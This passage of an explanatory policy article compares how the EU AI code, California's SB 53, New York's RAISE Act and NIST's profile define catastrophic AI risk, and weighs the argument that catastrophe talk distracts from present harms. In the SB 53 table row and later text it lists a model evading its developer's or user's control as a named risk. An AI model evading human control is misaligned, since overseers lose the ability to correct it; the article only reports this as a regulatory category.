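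Outsiders can't easily tell whether companies follow it. Companies send the full report on each model to the EU's AI Office and have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary for dealing with the risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compared five companies' safety frameworks with the code's rules on identifying risks, but the frameworks from OpenAI and Anthropic dated from April and May 2025, before the final code came out in July.

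The code's four risks don't match the companies' own lists either. Anthropic's risk reports leave cyberattacks to other documents, and OpenAI's framework does the same with manipulation. Either company may still be complying with the code, because it could assess the missing risk in its confidential report, but outsiders can't check how thoroughly it has done so.

### Thresholds in California and New York, and a longer American list

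California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk by its size and cause. New York's legislature used a similar definition when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and later amendments brought that law closer to California's. The voluntary *Generative AI Profile* (2024) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) instead lists 12 risks and just over 200 actions for managing them.

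| Text | What it covers | Minimum harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU code | Four risks that companies must always assess, plus the wider set | No number of deaths or dollars |
| SB 53 | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks or certain serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model evading its developer's or user's control | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident |
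| RAISE Act, as first passed | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; crimes by a model without meaningful human intervention | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage |
| NIST profile | 12 risks, from weapons to intellectual property | None |

These texts and the Delphi study define "catastrophic" very differently. California's threshold is just over 50 deaths or serious injuries, while the panel's is a million deaths. A low threshold makes sense for a law that requires companies to plan ahead and report problems, since regulators would want to know about an accident that killed 60 people. But an assessor can't use it to rank a chemical accident against a pandemic, because both are far above it.

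All four texts include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but they differ on almost everything else. For example, only the EU code and the NIST profile treat the manipulation of information as a separate risk.

NIST's 12 risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information; confabulation (confident false answers); dangerous, violent or hateful content; data privacy; environmental impacts; harmful bias; the ways people interact with AI, such as relying on it too much; information integrity; information security; intellectual property; obscene or abusive content; and problems with components from other suppliers. NIST lists them alphabetically rather than by severity, so information about weapons of mass destruction comes just before confabulation. An organisation that divided 100 hours equally among 200 actions would spend half an hour on each.

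Despite its length, the NIST profile has no separate entry for a model escaping human control, which both the EU code and SB 53 name. A longer list can therefore still leave out a risk that lawmakers elsewhere put among the gravest. As Saeri and colleagues point out, NIST tells organisations in its general framework for AI risk that they have to set priorities because their resources are limited. The profile leaves the choice of priorities to its users.

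### Harms that short lists leave out

Critics say short lists favour dramatic harms over discrimination, loss of privacy and slow damage to society. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based group that investigates automated decision-making, has argued that warnings about human extinction draw attention away from the harm AI already does.

An earlier draft of the EU code listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that companies must always assess. In March 2025 the drafters moved it to a wider set of risks. The European office of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that this made assessing risks to fundamental rights optional.

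California's definition can exclude slow harm because its threshold of more than 50 deaths applies to a single incident. It would cover a cyberattack that killed 52 people in an afternoon, but not a medical AI system that caused one avoidable death a week for a year. The medical deaths would also fall outside the definition because they wouldn't involve a weapon, a crime or a loss of control.

The Delphi results give the critics some support. Of the five risks that stayed above 10% even with cost-effective safeguards, three would mostly develop slowly: concentration of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm. Neither the EU's list of four risks nor California's definition includes any of them. The panel may have underrated such risks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may find it easier to imagine a security disaster reaching the top of the scale than to imagine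 gradual social change doing so.

Discrimination can also lead to large-scale harm. One participant in the study pointed to biased AI in immigration, law enforcement and military targeting. Someone who thinks of discrimination only as unfair hiring would miss these harms.

Supporters of the short list can reply that the AI Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models. A simple program for sorting job applications can discriminate, and rules that apply only to a handful of frontier developers wouldn't reach most of the companies that use such programs. Other European laws on discrimination and data protection apply to systems of any size. Fewer other laws cover weapons that only a frontier model could help to build.

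The final code also gives the wider set more force than the word "optional" suggests. Companies must draw on it when they compile their own lists, and they must report incidents involving breaches of EU law on fundamental rights within 15 days, compared with two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. But each company decides which risks from the wider set qualify as systemic. A company that didn't want to address discrimination could decide that it wasn't specific enough to advanced models, and the public might never see the reasoning.

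A developer's assessment may also be the wrong place to deal with some slow harms. A safety team can block questions about pathogens, but it can't do much about the distribution of income. Saeri and colleagues similarly think that risks from market structure belong to competition policy and labour protections. This is a good reason to give such risks to someone else, provided they have agreed to take them on. Otherwise nobody may look at the risks closely, as happened with the Deepwater Horizon well.

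### Whether one worry drives out another

The distraction argument holds that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda et al., 2025) reconstructs it as one of three common arguments against taking existential risk from AI seriously. It needs at least two premises, an empirical one that attention to catastrophe reduces attention to present harms and a value judgement that present harms deserve that attention more. Someone could accept the empirical premise and still think the shift in attention is justified.

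*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments on whether concern about catastrophic AI risk displaces concern about immediate harms. The 10,800 participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. People were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe to begin with.

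These large, preregistered experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the argument, in which every extra worry about extinction replaces a worry about bias. But a few headlines in an online survey can't reproduce years of news coverage, so a slower effect remains possible.

Public concern also differs from an assessor's effort because it has no fixed limit. Someone answering a survey can be very worried about both biological weapons and biased hiring, but an assessor who spends an extra day on biological weapons has a day less for everything else. Newspapers, legislatures and regulators have limits too, so one subject could displace another in their work even if the public cares about both.

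The change to the EU code looks like an example, since the drafters dropped discrimination from the list and kept four more dramatic risks. Concern about catastrophe could explain the change, but so could industry lobbying or the legal definition of systemic risk. The drafters could also have kept all five risks.

A better test would randomly assign assessors to read about either catastrophic or everyday harms, give them all the same system to assess and a fixed number of hours, and record how long they spent on each risk. It should test for displacement in both directions, because urgent, ordinary work can also crowd out attention to catastrophe. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code reported a similar problem at the AI Office. They said its few staff constantly faced urgent deadlines, so it was "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier of AI and work out what they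 meant for the office. They recommended a separate team for that task.
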